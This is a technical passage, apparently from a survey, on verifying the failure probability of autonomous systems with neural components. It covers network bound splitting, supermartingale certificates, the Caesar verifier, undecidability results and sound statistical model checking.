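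Wang and Tsiotras asked whether a network's answer stays correct with probability at least 0.95 when random noise disturbs its input. The table gives the share of cases each approach decided within two minutes, with the average time in brackets and timeouts counted as two minutes. The column for neurons shows the better version of their method, and the column for inputs an earlier branch-and-bound tool.

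| Network | Inputs | Splitting neurons | Splitting inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 48% (64 s) | 92% (15 s) |
| Text classifier | 30 | 99.8% (1 s) | 42% (74 s) |
| Handwritten digits, 2 layers of 256 | 784 | 100% (0.25 s) | 33% (80 s) |
| Handwritten digits, 10 layers of 1,024 | 784 | 57% (65 s) | 7% (112 s) |
| Small colour photos, 10 layers of 1,024 | 3,072 | 100% (7 s) | 43% (68 s) |
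| Small colour photos, 4 convolutional layers | 3,072 | 33% (85 s) | 0% (120 s) |

Splitting neurons works better for images, but the results are mixed for networks with five inputs or fewer. Splitting inputs did better on ACAS Xu and on a benchmark with four inputs, while splitting neurons did slightly better on a set of control networks with two to five inputs. The 92% for ACAS Xu is consistent with the two-hour timeouts that Li and colleagues report for a similar method, because the stopping conditions differ. A yes-or-no question with a threshold of 0.95 is settled as soon as the bracket lies on one side of 0.95, whereas Li and colleagues required every remaining box to have a probability below 0.00001.

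These results cover only extremely faint noise around one particular picture. For the digits, 99.7% of the noise lies within a distance of 0.02 from the original picture, or about 0.0007 per pixel. The results don't measure how the network performs over all the pictures a camera might take.

The reported answers are also statistical bounds, although the method could in principle give guaranteed ones. Computing the exact probability of a region with 784 dimensions takes too long, so Wang and Tsiotras estimated the probability of every branch from 100,000 samples. They report a confidence above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the decided cases, but their formula for that confidence uses estimated probabilities. The method needs bounded inputs, so they also cut off the outermost 0.3% of the noise. This makes little difference for a threshold of 0.95, but if a requirement allowed one failure in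 a million, that 0.3% would be 3,000 times the limit. Li and colleagues avoid this problem because they count any probability outside their boxes as undecided.

### One formula for program, network and requirement

The methods above analyse a network on its own, with a simple distribution over its inputs. An environment program also has branches, true-or-false facts and observations, and the controller after the network has its own rules. Weighted model integration puts all of these into one formula. Morettin and colleagues propose it as a common basis for the probabilistic verification of systems with learned parts.

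The formula combines true-or-false statements with linear inequalities over real numbers. It can encode a ReLU directly as "if *h* > 0 then the output is *h*, otherwise 0", where *h* is a weighted sum of the inputs. It can also encode decision trees, convolutions and ordinary control rules. A separate weight function gives the probability density. A solver goes through every consistent way of making the statements true or false, integrates the density over the region each one describes, and adds up the results.

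To see this at work, add glare to the tiny network. Glare has probability 0.1 and lowers the highest safe output from 1 to 0.5. Four combinations can lead to a violation:

| Glare | Positive inputs | Violation if | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Both | *x* + *y* > 1 | 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.1125 |
| Yes | Both | *x* + *y* > 0.5 | 0.1 × 0.219 = 0.0219 |
| Yes | Only *x* | *x* > 0.5 | 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.0125 |
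| Yes | Only *y* | *y* > 0.5 | 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.0125 |

The total is 0.159. If a sensor reports that *x* is positive, we exclude the last row, which leaves 0.147. Dividing this by the probability of the report, 0.5, gives 0.294.

Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues presented FairSquare, a forerunner of this approach, in 2017. It takes one program that describes a population and another that makes decisions about its members, such as whom to hire. The decision program can contain a decision tree or a small neural network. The requirement compares two groups. For example, the hiring rate of one may have to be at least 80% of the other's. Each hiring rate is a conditional probability, so the comparison is a quotient of quotients, and small uncertainties in the probabilities add up in the result. If one rate lies between 0.20 and 0.22 and the other between 0.25 and 0.26, their ratio lies between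 0.77 and 0.88, which leaves the 80% requirement undecided.

Unlike FairSquare, the common formula lets the verifier include a second copy of the system and compare the two. Morettin and colleagues use the example of a gate that opens if one network recognises an authorised person and another estimates that the person is at most 4 metres away. One copy receives the clean picture and the other a noisy one, and the solver computes the probability that both make the same decision.

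A requirement can also contain a network. "If there is a stop sign in front of the camera, the car slows down" is hard to express in pixels, but a separate classifier can detect the stop sign. The result is then the probability that the car slows down given that this classifier detects a stop sign. If the classifier misses the same worn signs as the car does, the calculation excludes those cases and the car looks safer than it is. Morettin and colleagues therefore assume that somebody has certified the classifier.

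Approximating the density introduces further error. Solvers work best with polynomials, so one has to approximate a bell curve with a piecewise polynomial. The integral is then exact only for the approximation, so a guaranteed bound for the original distribution also requires bounding the approximation error and adding it to the result. Morettin and colleagues include no experiments and leave systems that act over several steps to future work.

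### Why exact probabilities are hard

A solver can show that a system can fail by finding one violating input, but to compute the failure probability it must measure the whole set of violating inputs. If a program flips *n* fair coins and returns true when the results satisfy a logical formula, multiplying its probability of returning true by 2ⁿ gives the number of solutions of the formula. A fast method for computing such probabilities would therefore also be a fast method for counting the solutions of any logical formula.

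Problems at least this difficult are called #P-hard, or counting-hard, and no known algorithm solves them efficiently in every case. Weighted model integration is counting-hard for two separate reasons. The number of consistent combinations can grow exponentially, and computing the volume of even a single flat-sided region is counting-hard in high dimensions.

This describes the worst case. The factories have exponentially many joint states, but their diagram stays small because the factories are nearly independent. Brackets also help, because they let the verifier stop long before it has the exact value.

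### A generative model as the renderer

Each of TaxiNet's camera pictures consists of 360 × 200 × 3 = 216,000 values, and nobody can write down a realistic input distribution over them. A generative model, which is a network trained to turn a few numbers into a realistic picture, can supply one. Some of these numbers describe the scene, such as the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. The others are random and account for everything else that varies, such as shadows and worn paint.

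The generator's output is the perception network's input, so the two can be joined into one network. If the generator has two scene inputs and three random ones, the joined network has five inputs, and the pixels become an intermediate layer. The verifier can then split a five-dimensional box without handling a distribution over 216,000 values. If both networks use only ReLUs, so does the joined one, and all the methods in this section apply to it in principle.

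This method can fill in a perception abstraction with guaranteed bounds. In the braking example, the detection rate fell with distance, so an average over the bin from 30 to 40 metres hid the lower rate at the far end. The verifier instead treats the distance within the bin as an unresolved choice and splits the random inputs into boxes. Some boxes lead to a detection at every distance in the bin, and their total probability is a lower limit on the detection rate. Others lead to a miss at every distance, and 1 minus their total probability is an upper limit. If the totals are 0.35 and 0.30, the detection rate lies between 0.35 and 0.70 at every distance in the bin. An interval MDP can use these limits directly, without the fitted curve that Cleaveland and colleagues needed to widen their intervals.

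The bounds hold only for images from the generator, and whether these resemble real images has to be tested. The program must also specify how long the random inputs stay fixed. Drawing new ones for every frame would repeat the mistake of the pooled Markov chain, because a shadow or a dirty lens persists from one frame to the next.

The main obstacle is size. A generator that produces detailed pictures is usually a large network, and the verifier has to cover its entire range of random inputs. Far more neurons change sign over that range than in the tiny balls of noise that Wang and Tsiotras examined. For now, the approach is realistic only for small generators and low-resolution pictures.

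### What size of system is feasible

For programs without a large network, the limit depends more on the program's structure than on its length. Decision diagrams can handle models with many thousands of joint states if the parts of the model are mostly independent, but a short program that compares several continuous variables can be too hard for an exact solver.

For a network with about five inputs and 300 neurons, current tools can compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds one to eight percentage points apart within minutes. With nine inputs, the bounds can be too far apart to be useful. For networks with thousands of neurons and image inputs, the tools can often answer a yes-or-no question about faint noise within two minutes, but they rely on a statistical bound.

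These bounds are far too loose to check a requirement of one failure in a million. For the tiny two-input network, reducing the undecided probability from 0.25 to one in a million would take 18 rounds after the first and leave about 260,000 undecided squares. For an ACAS Xu network, going from 0.015 to one in a million would take about 14 halvings. If each halving requires 16 times as many boxes, the total would grow by a factor of about 10¹⁷. Careful cutting reduces this growth, as does a boundary that lies where inputs are improbable, but the gap to close is very large.

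In a closed loop, a run of 30 decisions uses the network 30 times, so a formula for the whole run contains 30 copies of the network. For ACAS Xu, that means 9,000 neurons instead of 300. If each picture also has two random inputs, the run has 60 more dimensions. It is usually more practical to analyse the network once for each bin of the state, put the resulting limits into an interval MDP, and handle the steps with a model checker, although the bound is looser.

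The developers of general-purpose tools have drawn a similar conclusion. NNV is a verification toolbox that computes the set of all outputs a network can produce for a given set of inputs. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report in *NNV3* that computing this set exactly can become intractable for large networks, because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of neurons that can change sign. They say exact methods fail, for example, on networks that label every pixel of a medical scan. For such networks, the new version of the toolbox has a second mode that samples inputs and runs the network on them. This mode works for any architecture, and its running time depends on how long the network takes to run, but its guarantee is statistical.

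## Proving bounds for programs with loops and no time limit

A car that has drifted out of its lane keeps correcting until it is back on the centre line, and the number of corrections isn't known in advance. If the analysis stops after 30 steps, as it did for the taxiing aircraft, the bound covers only those 30 steps. Two methods from program verification give bounds that are guaranteed to hold however long the run lasts, and both need only one condition on a single pass through the loop.

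The following program describes the drifting car, with invented numbers:

```
1  d := 1
2  while 0 < d < 5:
3      if flip(0.2) then d := d + 1 else d := d - 1
4  return d = 5
```

The variable `d` is the car's deviation from the centre line, in units of 30 centimetres. Each decision moves the car one unit farther out with probability 0.2 and one unit back with probability 0.8. A run ends safely at 0 and fails at 5, and it can last any length of time before reaching either. The program has only six states, so PRISM could solve it exactly. The exact probability of failure is 3/1023, or about 0.29%, and we can compare the two methods' results with it.

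### Calculating backwards from the outcome

The weakest preexpectation of a program is the expected value of some quantity at the end of a run, written as a function of the variables at the start. To get a failure probability, we choose a quantity *f* that is 1 for a bad outcome (here, `d` is 5) and 0 for any other. We calculate the preexpectation backwards from the last statement, with one rule for each kind of statement. The rules below follow *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (Basgöze, Batz and colleagues, 2026).

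| Statement | Expected value of *f* before the statement |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | *f* with *e* in place of *x* |
| *A* with probability *p*, otherwise *B* | *p* × (value for *A*) + (1 − *p*) × (value for *B*) |
| `if c then A else B` | value for *A* where *c* holds, value for *B* elsewhere |
| *A*, then *B* | apply the rule for *B*, then the rule for *A* to the result |
| unresolved choice of *A* or *B* | the larger of the two values |
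| `observe c` | *f* where *c* holds, 0 elsewhere |
| `while c: A` | the smallest non-negative *F* that equals its own value before *A* where *c* holds, and *f* elsewhere |

(For an unresolved choice, Basgöze and colleagues take the smaller value, which is the worst case if *f* stands for success.)

Line 3 of the program turns *f*(d) into 0.2 × *f*(d + 1) + 0.8 × *f*(d − 1). The rule for loops uses the smallest solution because of runs that never end. For a loop that does nothing forever, every function satisfies the equation, but the program never returns a bad outcome, so the right answer is 0.

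We can approach the smallest solution from below by allowing only a limited number of passes. The car can reach 5 within four passes only by moving outwards every time, which has probability 0.2⁴ = 0.16%. The probability rises to 0.24% within six passes and 0.28% within ten. These are lower bounds, like those from exploring a program step by step.

For an upper bound, we guess a function *I* and check three conditions:

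- *I*(d) is never negative.
- *I*(5) is at least 1.
- *I*(d) ≥ 0.2 × *I*(d + 1) + 0.8 × *I*(d − 1) for every d from 1 to 4.

A function that passes is a loop invariant, and its value at the start of the loop is an upper bound on the failure probability. The function 4^(d−5) passes, because

0.2 × 4^(d−4) + 0.8 × 4^(d−6) = (0.8 + 0.2) × 4^(d−5) = 4^(d−5).

At d = 1 it equals 1/256, so the car fails with probability at most 0.39%.

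The proof is by induction on the number of passes. The base case counts no run of the loop as finished, so the calculated failure probability is 0, which cannot exceed *I*. Suppose the failure probability within *n* passes is at most *I* in every state. One more pass averages those probabilities over the next state, and the third condition keeps the average of *I* over the next state at or below its value in the current state. So the failure probability within *n* + 1 passes is also at most *I*, and the same holds in the limit. Verifiers call this rule Park induction.

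### A quantity that never rises

The second method uses supermartingales, which come from the mathematics of gambling. A supermartingale assigns each state a number whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. Huang and colleagues give the example of a gambler's money in an unfair game.

The proof assigns the value 4^(d−5) to each state of the lane program and keeps it fixed once the run ends. After any number of steps, the expected value is at most the starting value, 1/256. If *p* is the probability that the car has reached 5 by then, the runs in which it has done so contribute at least *p* × 1 to the expected value. The other runs contribute at least 0, so *p* is at most 1/256. This bound is the same for any number of steps, so it holds without a time limit.

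It also explains the gap between 0.39% and 0.29%. A safe run ends with the value 1/1024, which the bound counts as risk. The program ends with probability 1 and the expected value of this function stays constant, so 1/256 = *p* + (1 − *p*)/1024, which gives *p* = 3/1023.

The quantity must not become negative. For example, the function d − 4 equals 1 at the unsafe deviation and falls by 0.6 per step on average, but it starts at −3, which would give an impossible bound of −3 on the probability of failure. This happens because negative values on safe runs cancel out the positive values on failing ones. Huang and colleagues found a counterexample to a published rule for proving that nested loops terminate, and traced part of the problem to a subtler version of this mistake, a missing non-negativity requirement.

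The method works just as well with real numbers. Suppose each decision moves the car by a random amount, uniform between 2 units back and 1 unit out. The run ends at 0 or below and fails at 5 or above. There are now infinitely many deviations, but e^(1.5(d−5)) is still a supermartingale, because one step multiplies it on average by

(e^1.5 − e^−3) / 4.5 = 0.985.

If the car starts at a deviation of 1, it fails with probability at most e^−6, or 0.25%. The same function covers every starting point between 0 and 5 without bins.

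These bounds apply to a single drift. If a car drifts 100 times and each drift is an independent run of the original program, the probability of at least one failure is at most 1 − (255/256)¹⁰⁰, or about 32%. If the car keeps drifting forever, it will eventually fail with probability 1, so no method can prove a bound below 1.

### Why the two methods agree

The three conditions on the loop invariant are the same as those on the supermartingale. *Ranking and Repulsing Supermartingales for Reachability in Probabilistic Programs* (Takisaka, Oyabu and colleagues, 2018) proves this for programs with real variables and unresolved choices. The probability of ever reaching a bad state is the smallest solution of the loop equation. Applying the equation once to a non-negative supermartingale that is at least 1 on bad states cannot increase it, though its values on those states may exceed 1. Any such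 function is at least as large as the smallest solution, so it bounds this probability from above. When a program has unresolved choices, the expected value must not rise under any of them, and the bound then holds for every scheduler.

A certificate is a function that proves a bound by meeting conditions like these. Takisaka and colleagues also prove that a certificate for the exact value always exists, because the failure probability itself, as a function of the state, meets all the conditions. But this is the function we couldn't calculate in the first place, and it may have no convenient formula.

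Lower bounds need different rules, because reversing the inequality is unsound. For a program that loops forever without failing, the constant function 1 satisfies the reversed inequality, but the failure probability is 0. Takisaka and colleagues look for a function that is at most 1 everywhere and whose value in each state outside the target is at most 0.999 times its expected value after the next step. A positive value must therefore grow on average as long as the run continues, and a run that never reaches the target cannot sustain that growth because the value cannot exceed 1. Using this rule, their solver showed within a few hundredths of a second that a queueing program has a probability of at least 0.751 of finishing before its queue grows past 10.

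An engineer who wants only an upper bound still needs this rule if the program contains an observation, because the upper bound requires a lower bound on the probability of passing that observation.

### Searching for the function automatically

Most certificates are harder to guess than 4^(d−5). The usual approach is to fix a template, such as *a* × d + *b*, and let a solver find the coefficients that give the smallest starting value. For the lane program, the best linear function is d/5, with a bound of 20%. Higher degrees help a lot if we require the conditions only at whole-number deviations:

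| Template | Best bound for the lane program |
|---|---|
| Linear | 20% |
| Quadratic | 2.9% |
| Cubic | 0.80% |
| Degree 4 | 0.38% |
| Degree 5 | 0.29% (exact) |

Degree 5 is exact here only because six coefficients can fit any values at six points.

With real variables, the conditions must hold at infinitely many points, while a solver can handle only finitely many constraints. Farkas' lemma solves this problem for linear templates. A linear function is non-negative everywhere between 0 and 5 exactly if it can be written as

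λ₀ + λ₁ × d + λ₂ × (5 − d)

with all three λs non-negative. The solver therefore looks for the λs together with *a* and *b*, which is an ordinary linear optimisation problem. Akshay, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023), in *MDPs as Distribution Transformers*, use Handelman's theorem when polynomials arise. It allows products of the constraints, such as d × (5 − d), in the sum.

The choice of template limits how tight the bound can be. For one random walk with an exact failure probability of 0.116, the supermartingale that Takisaka and colleagues found gave a loose bound of 0.505. On the queueing program, with less favourable settings, a quadratic template gave a bound of 0.655 after about 530 seconds. This was tighter than the linear bound but took far longer to compute, and a cubic template did not improve it. With other settings, neither gave a bound below 1.

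Another approach, inductive synthesis, alternates between guessing and checking. Suppose the first guess for the lane program is d³/125. The check fails at d = 1, where the value is 1/125 but the expected next value is 0.2 × 8/125 = 1.6/125. Later guesses must satisfy the condition at d = 1. A later guess might be (1.5d³ − 3d² + 2.5d)/125, which passes everywhere.

Both functions start at 1/125. The failure probability is below 1/125, so the bound was correct, although the first function didn't prove it.

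### Neural networks as certificates

The guess can also be a neural network, which can take shapes that no low-degree polynomial can. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes the usual procedure:

1. Sample states and simulate the steps that follow them.
2. Train a network to meet the certificate's conditions at these samples.
3. Use a solver and the full equations of the system to search for any state where a condition fails.
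4. If there is one, add it to the samples and train again.

The solver is usually an SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. The guarantee depends only on step 3, so if the check succeeds, the certificate is valid even if the samples were chosen poorly.

This works for systems whose controller is also a network, and training can adjust the controller and the certificate together. Abate contrasts this with methods that prove only that a suitable control action exists in each state, which the controller must compute later.

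If the two networks are too complex for an SMT solver, a checker can divide the state space into cells. Suppose the certificate's expected value falls by 0.02 at the centre of a cell, and the size of this fall can change by at most 0.5 per unit of distance. The expected value then cannot rise anywhere within 0.04 units of the centre, so one calculation covers a cell 0.08 units wide. The checker can bound the controller's output over a whole cell with the same techniques as for splitting a network's inputs.

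A state variable with a range of 5 units requires 63 such cells. Two variables with that range require about 4,000, four require about 16 million, and six require about 63 billion. Larger cells suffice wherever the expected value falls steeply, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of variables. Published examples with learned controllers have typically had two to four state variables and networks of at most a few hundred neurons. That is enough for a pendulum or a simple lane-keeping model, but not for a junction with several other cars.

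### Caesar and larger programs

Caesar is an open-source verifier that checks such proofs mechanically. *Caesar* (Schröer, Batz and colleagues, 2026) reports on five years of the tool's development. The user supplies the program, the bound to prove, and an invariant or other proof rule for each loop. Caesar calculates backwards through the program, turns the proof into one formula, and passes it to the SMT solver Z3. The result is a proof, a counterexample or "unknown".

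One of their examples sends a number of packets over a noisy channel. Each attempt fails with probability 0.01, and the program gives up if one packet fails a maximum number of times in a row. The bound to prove is

P(giving up) ≤ 1 − (1 − 0.01^attempts)^packets.

For 100 packets and two attempts each, this is about 1%, and a third attempt lowers it to 0.01%. A model checker would have to analyse each combination separately, whereas the formula covers all of them.

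Caesar supports several other proof rules. Each gives either an overestimate (a number at least as large as the true expected value) or an underestimate (a number at most as large), and users can easily confuse the two. Proving an upper bound requires an overestimate, while refuting one requires an underestimate, for example from running the loop a limited number of times. Caesar warns about unsound combinations of rule and goal.

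Caesar checked the programs in *A Deductive Verification Infrastructure for Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (2023), which had between 19 and 270 lines, in 0.2 seconds on average and never more than 2.3 seconds. These times do not include finding the invariants. If the program and all the functions in the proof are linear, checking an invariant is decidable, meaning an algorithm can always determine whether the invariant holds. Schröer and colleagues plan to add automatic searches for invariants, including suggestions from language models. A bad suggestion would waste time but could not lead to a false bound, because Caesar would still check it.

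An environment program poses a more basic difficulty because Caesar's language supports random draws only from discrete distributions. Users can approximate a continuous distribution by dividing it into slices and taking the highest or lowest value in each, but Schröer and colleagues expect heavy use of continuous distributions to be a challenge in machine-learning applications.

The formulas can also become enormous. Basgöze and colleagues illustrate this with a loop over an array of *N* numbers. For each positive entry, the program flips a fair coin and sets a variable *x* to zero if it lands heads. A formula that lists every case for the expected final value of *x* has 2^*N* of them, one for each pattern of positive entries. But only the number of positive entries matters, because each one halves the expected value.

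A typed extended decision diagram takes advantage of this. Like the diagrams in Dice, it merges branches with the same continuation. Its nodes can hold conditions such as "the third entry is positive" instead of single random draws, and its endpoints can hold expressions such as *x*/4, so it can represent a function over infinitely many states. For the array program, the diagram's size grows with the square of *N* instead of doubling with each entry.

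An SMT solver also removes branches whose conditions contradict one another. In an example with 40 repetitions, this reduced a diagram from 1,923,612 nodes to 1,723. Basgöze and colleagues used these diagrams to verify a network protocol with 25 participants and array programs with hundreds of entries, both up from 5. Their tool still handles only discrete programs.

### Requirements without an end

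A single moment can violate the requirement "the car never gets too close". Other requirements concern what happens again and again, such as "if warnings keep recurring, the driver keeps taking over". No finite part of a run can violate this second kind, because the driver might still take over later. Both requirements are omega-regular, meaning that a finite automaton can track them along an infinite run.

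The second example is a Streett condition on two sets of states, "warning" and "driver in control". A run satisfies it by visiting warning states only finitely often or driver-in-control states infinitely often. On average, a suitable supermartingale falls by at least a fixed amount in warning states, may rise while the driver is in control, and does not rise anywhere else. If the driver eventually stops taking over, the supermartingale can no longer rise on average, and it falls on average with each further warning. Since it cannot go below zero, the warnings must stop with probability 1.

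The non-negativity requirement often makes such functions hard to find. For example, a loop might run while *x* ≥ 0, and on each pass add 1 to *y* and subtract *y* from *x*. The function *x* proves that this loop ends, but it becomes negative on the last pass. The function max(*x* + 1, 0) stays non-negative but isn't linear, so a solver with linear templates won't find it.

With random draws, negative values after the loop can invalidate the proof. Takisaka and colleagues (2026), who work on relaxing this requirement, discuss a loop in which *y* starts at 1. Each pass adds 1 to *y* and then, with probability 2^(−*y*), sets *x* to −2^*y* and ends the loop. The probability that the loop ever ends is at most 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, or one half. Yet *x* falls by exactly 1 per pass on average, which would seem to prove that the loop ends. The average stays at 1 because the drops grow larger as they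 become rarer.

They prove that this kind of error cannot occur with polynomial templates if every random draw has a limited range and branch probabilities are constant. Their solver can therefore use functions that are negative in some places. On 170 synthetic programs, this raised the share of successful proofs by 20.0 to 23.5 percentage points. These proofs show only that a requirement holds with probability 1.

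Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming*, compute upper and lower bounds on the probability instead. They also allow conditioning on an event during the run, as in "the probability that the car always keeps its distance, given that the alarm eventually sounds". Their tool, TPInfer, translates the requirement into an automaton and separates the states that a run must eventually stop visiting from those it must keep visiting forever. It counts visits to the first group and steps since the last visit to the second. Certificates similar to the supermartingales above then bound the probabilities. TPInfer does not handle unresolved choices, so an engineer would have to specify the other driver's behaviour first.

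Other long-run requirements concern a whole fleet, for example that at least a quarter of the cars are available at any time. Akshay and colleagues study such requirements on a small model with three states, A, B and C. At each step, everything in A moves to B, everything in B moves to C, and half of C moves to A. C must always hold at least 1/4.

This condition alone is not an invariant. If A holds 3/4 and C holds 1/4, C falls to 1/8 at the next step. Adding "A holds at most 1/2" makes the proof work. A never receives more than half of C, and when A holds at most 1/2, C holds at least 1/4 at the next step.

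Akshay and colleagues again use templates to find the extra condition. A method that always gives an answer is unlikely, because the general problem, even for finite Markov chains, is at least as hard as the Positivity problem, a long-standing open question in number theory.

### What no algorithm can decide

Programs with unlimited loops pose a more fundamental difficulty than long computing times. Kaminski and Katoen classified the main questions by the number of alternations between "there is" and "for every" needed to state them. The results below come from *Analyzing Expected Outcomes and Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Programs is Hard* (Kaminski and Katoen, 2014) and *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (2015).

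| Question about a program | What has to be true | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Is the expected value above *q*? | There is a number of steps after which the value so far exceeds *q* | Σ₁ |
| Is it below *q*? | There is a margin such that, for every number of steps, the value so far stays below *q* by that margin | Σ₂ |
| Is it exactly *q*? | It never exceeds *q*, and for every margin there is a number of steps that brings it that close | Π₂ |
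| Does a run end with probability 1? | For every margin there is a number of steps after which the chance of still running is smaller | Π₂ |
| Is the expected running time finite? | There is a limit that the average time so far never exceeds, for every number of steps | Σ₂ |
| Is it finite for every input? | For every input there is such a limit | Π₃ |

Each of these problems is complete for its class, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class. For the first question, an algorithm can eventually confirm every true "yes" by running the program for more and more steps. No algorithm can do this for the others, including the second, which is the one a safety case needs. Deciding whether an ordinary program halts on a given input (the halting problem) is also in Σ₁, so deciding whether a probabilistic program ends with probability 1 is harder.

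The theorem guarantees that a certificate for the exact bound always exists, but no algorithm can find a usable description of it in every case. If a solver fails, the engineer can't tell whether the requirement is false or the template was too simple.

Upper bounds are much easier to prove once we know that the program ends with probability 1, because every run then eventually counts as either safe or failed. In the lane program, d/0.6 falls by 1 per step on average, so a run takes at most 1.67 steps on average and ends with probability 1. We can then explore runs from the start and count the unfinished ones as possible failures. After ten passes, we know the failure probability is between 0.28% and 0.78%, and after twenty, between 0.293% and 0.300%. For a program with more variables, there may be too many runs to explore, and a certificate is still the better option.

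### Why camera images need an abstraction

To check a certificate, a verifier has to average it over the possible next states. In the lane program, this average has two terms. In a real car, the next state depends on how the network interprets the next picture, so the average covers every picture the camera might take from the current position. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of those pictures. Abate describes learned modules in such models as black boxes, known only through recorded inputs and outputs, but the solver that checks a certificate needs the full equations.

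A generative model could supply the missing formula, but it is hard to bound one together with a perception network even once. Here the verifier would have to bound both, together with the certificate, in every cell of the state space.

For now, a perception abstraction has to replace the camera and network. It can give intervals instead of exact probabilities. Suppose tests show that a decision moves the car outwards with a probability between 0.15 and 0.25, depending on the conditions. The function 4^(d−5) no longer works, because at 0.25 its expected value rises by 19% per step. The function 3^(d−5) works, because its expected value stays the same at 0.25 (0.25 × 3 + 0.75 / 3 = 1) and falls at smaller probabilities. The bound is 3^−4, or 1.2%, and it holds even if the probability changes within this range at every step.

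A certificate can also account for a hidden cause. Suppose 10% of drives have glare, which raises the probability of moving outwards from 0.2 to 0.6 for the whole drive. An interval from 0.2 to 0.6 allows glare on every drive, so it gives a bound of 38%. If glare is a second variable in the program, the certificate can have one formula for drives with glare and another for drives without it. The certificate's starting value is then the weighted average of the two formulas' starting values. With the exact formulas, the bound is 0.1 × 38.4% + 0.9 × 0.29% = 4.1%.

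The probabilities are still estimated from labelled pictures. If the interval from 0.15 to 0.25 is correct with 99% confidence, the 1.2% bound also holds with only 99% confidence, even though Caesar could verify every step of the proof.

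## Estimating the failure probability by simulation

Statistical model checking treats the car, its network and the simulator as a black box. It only has to run them, so it does not need equations for everything in the loop, as checking a certificate does. It draws complete runs from the environment program, counts those that violate the requirement, and uses the count to compute a statistical bound on the failure probability. The number of runs it needs does not depend on the size of the network or the number of features, so an engineer can use it on systems far too large for the methods above.

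### From a count to a bound

Suppose *k* of *n* independent runs fail. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit at confidence *c* is the largest failure probability at which *k* or fewer failures would still occur with probability at least 1 − *c*. If no run fails, the only term left is (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability of *n* clean runs, and the limit is

p = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n).

For 1,000 runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure probability at 99.9% confidence is 1 − 0.001^(1/1000) = 0.0069, so the success rate is at least 99.31%. One failure among the 1,000 runs would raise the limit from 0.69% to 0.92%.

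| Failure probability to rule out | Clean runs at 95% confidence | Clean runs at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 6.9 million |

Lowering the limit on the failure probability tenfold takes ten times as many runs, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% only a little more than doubles the number.

The Clopper–Pearson limit is also tighter than the one from Hoeffding's inequality. For 130 failures in 1,000 runs of the five-line braking program, the limit at 95% confidence is about 0.149 with Clopper–Pearson and about 0.17 with Hoeffding. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends Clopper–Pearson for this reason. To estimate a probability to within one percentage point either way at 95% confidence, Clopper–Pearson needs at most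 9,701 runs, compared with 18,445 for the Hoeffding-type bound that many tools use.

Each run counts once, however many pictures the network processes in it. Scenic draws its runs independently, as the formula requires. If an engineer tests six values of an unresolved choice, such as the braking delay, and gets 1,000 runs without a failure for each, the upper limit on each failure probability is 0.69% at 99.9% confidence. To have 99.9% confidence in all six limits together, the engineer needs about 99.98% confidence in each, which raises each limit to 0.87%.

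### Mistakes that void the guarantee

Budde and colleagues call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as the stated confidence, whatever the true value is. The textbook interval does not meet this standard when the true value is near zero. Its half-width at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed failure rate, so after 1,000 runs without a failure the interval contains only zero. If the true failure probability is 0.1%, 1,000 runs will all succeed 37% of the time, so the supposed 95% interval misses the true value at least that often. Several refined intervals, such as Wilson's, reach the stated confidence only on average over all possible failure probabilities, so they can still fall short of it for a system whose failure probability is close to zero.

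These intervals are common in practice. In the survey by Budde and colleagues, five of eight tools used a sound method by default when the user fixed the number of runs, but only two of ten did when the user specified a precision and the tool determined the number of runs.

Stopping when the result looks good also invalidates the guarantee. Suppose a car fails in exactly 1% of runs, and an engineer wants to show at 95% confidence that it fails less often. The car has a 5% chance of completing the 299 runs without a failure. If the engineer starts again after each failed attempt, up to ten times, that chance rises to 40%. The chance is the same if the engineer tests ten equally bad networks once each and reports only one that passes. An engineer who plans for ten attempts can divide the permitted error equally among them, but each attempt then needs 528 runs without a failure.

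A less obvious version is to recompute the interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. When the failure probability is near zero, the interval is narrowest if few failures have occurred, so the rule tends to stop when failures have been rare by chance. Budde and colleagues point out that this makes even Clopper–Pearson unsound. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs beforehand, as the verification tool in *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) does. Another is to allocate part of the permitted error to a rough first estimate and use that estimate to choose the number of runs for a second stage.

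Changing the system also invalidates the count. Suppose 5 of 1,000 runs fail, the engineer retrains the network on those five scenes, and all 1,000 scenes then pass. The 0.69% limit does not apply, because the engineer used some of the test scenes to build the new network. The 995 runs that the old network passed do not count towards the new one either, because it may fail where the old one worked. The engineer needs to test the new network on 1,000 new scenes.

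### Searching for failures with VerifAI

Plain sampling spends almost all its runs on uneventful drives. An engineer who wants to find and repair failures can use falsification instead. VerifAI, a toolkit that Dreossi, Fremont and Ghosh introduced with colleagues in 2019, automates it as a loop:

1. A sampler picks a point in the semantic feature space, such as a gap, a time of day and a braking delay.
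2. The simulator runs the system from there.
3. A monitor gives the run a score for how well it met the requirement.
4. VerifAI stores any violation in a table, and the sampler uses the score to pick the next point.

The score, called robustness, is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it violates it. For the 5-metre requirement, the score can be the smallest distance during the run, in metres, minus 5. A run with a smallest distance of 5.3 metres scores 0.3, and one with a smallest distance of 4.2 metres scores −0.8. The search can therefore move towards near misses before it has found a failure.

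VerifAI's *Search Techniques* lists five samplers:

| Sampler | How it picks the next point |
|---|---|
| Random | Independently, from a fixed distribution |
| Halton | From a fixed sequence that fills the space evenly |
| Cross-entropy | From a distribution that it keeps shifting towards low scores |
| Simulated annealing | By a random step from the current point, accepting worse points less and less often |
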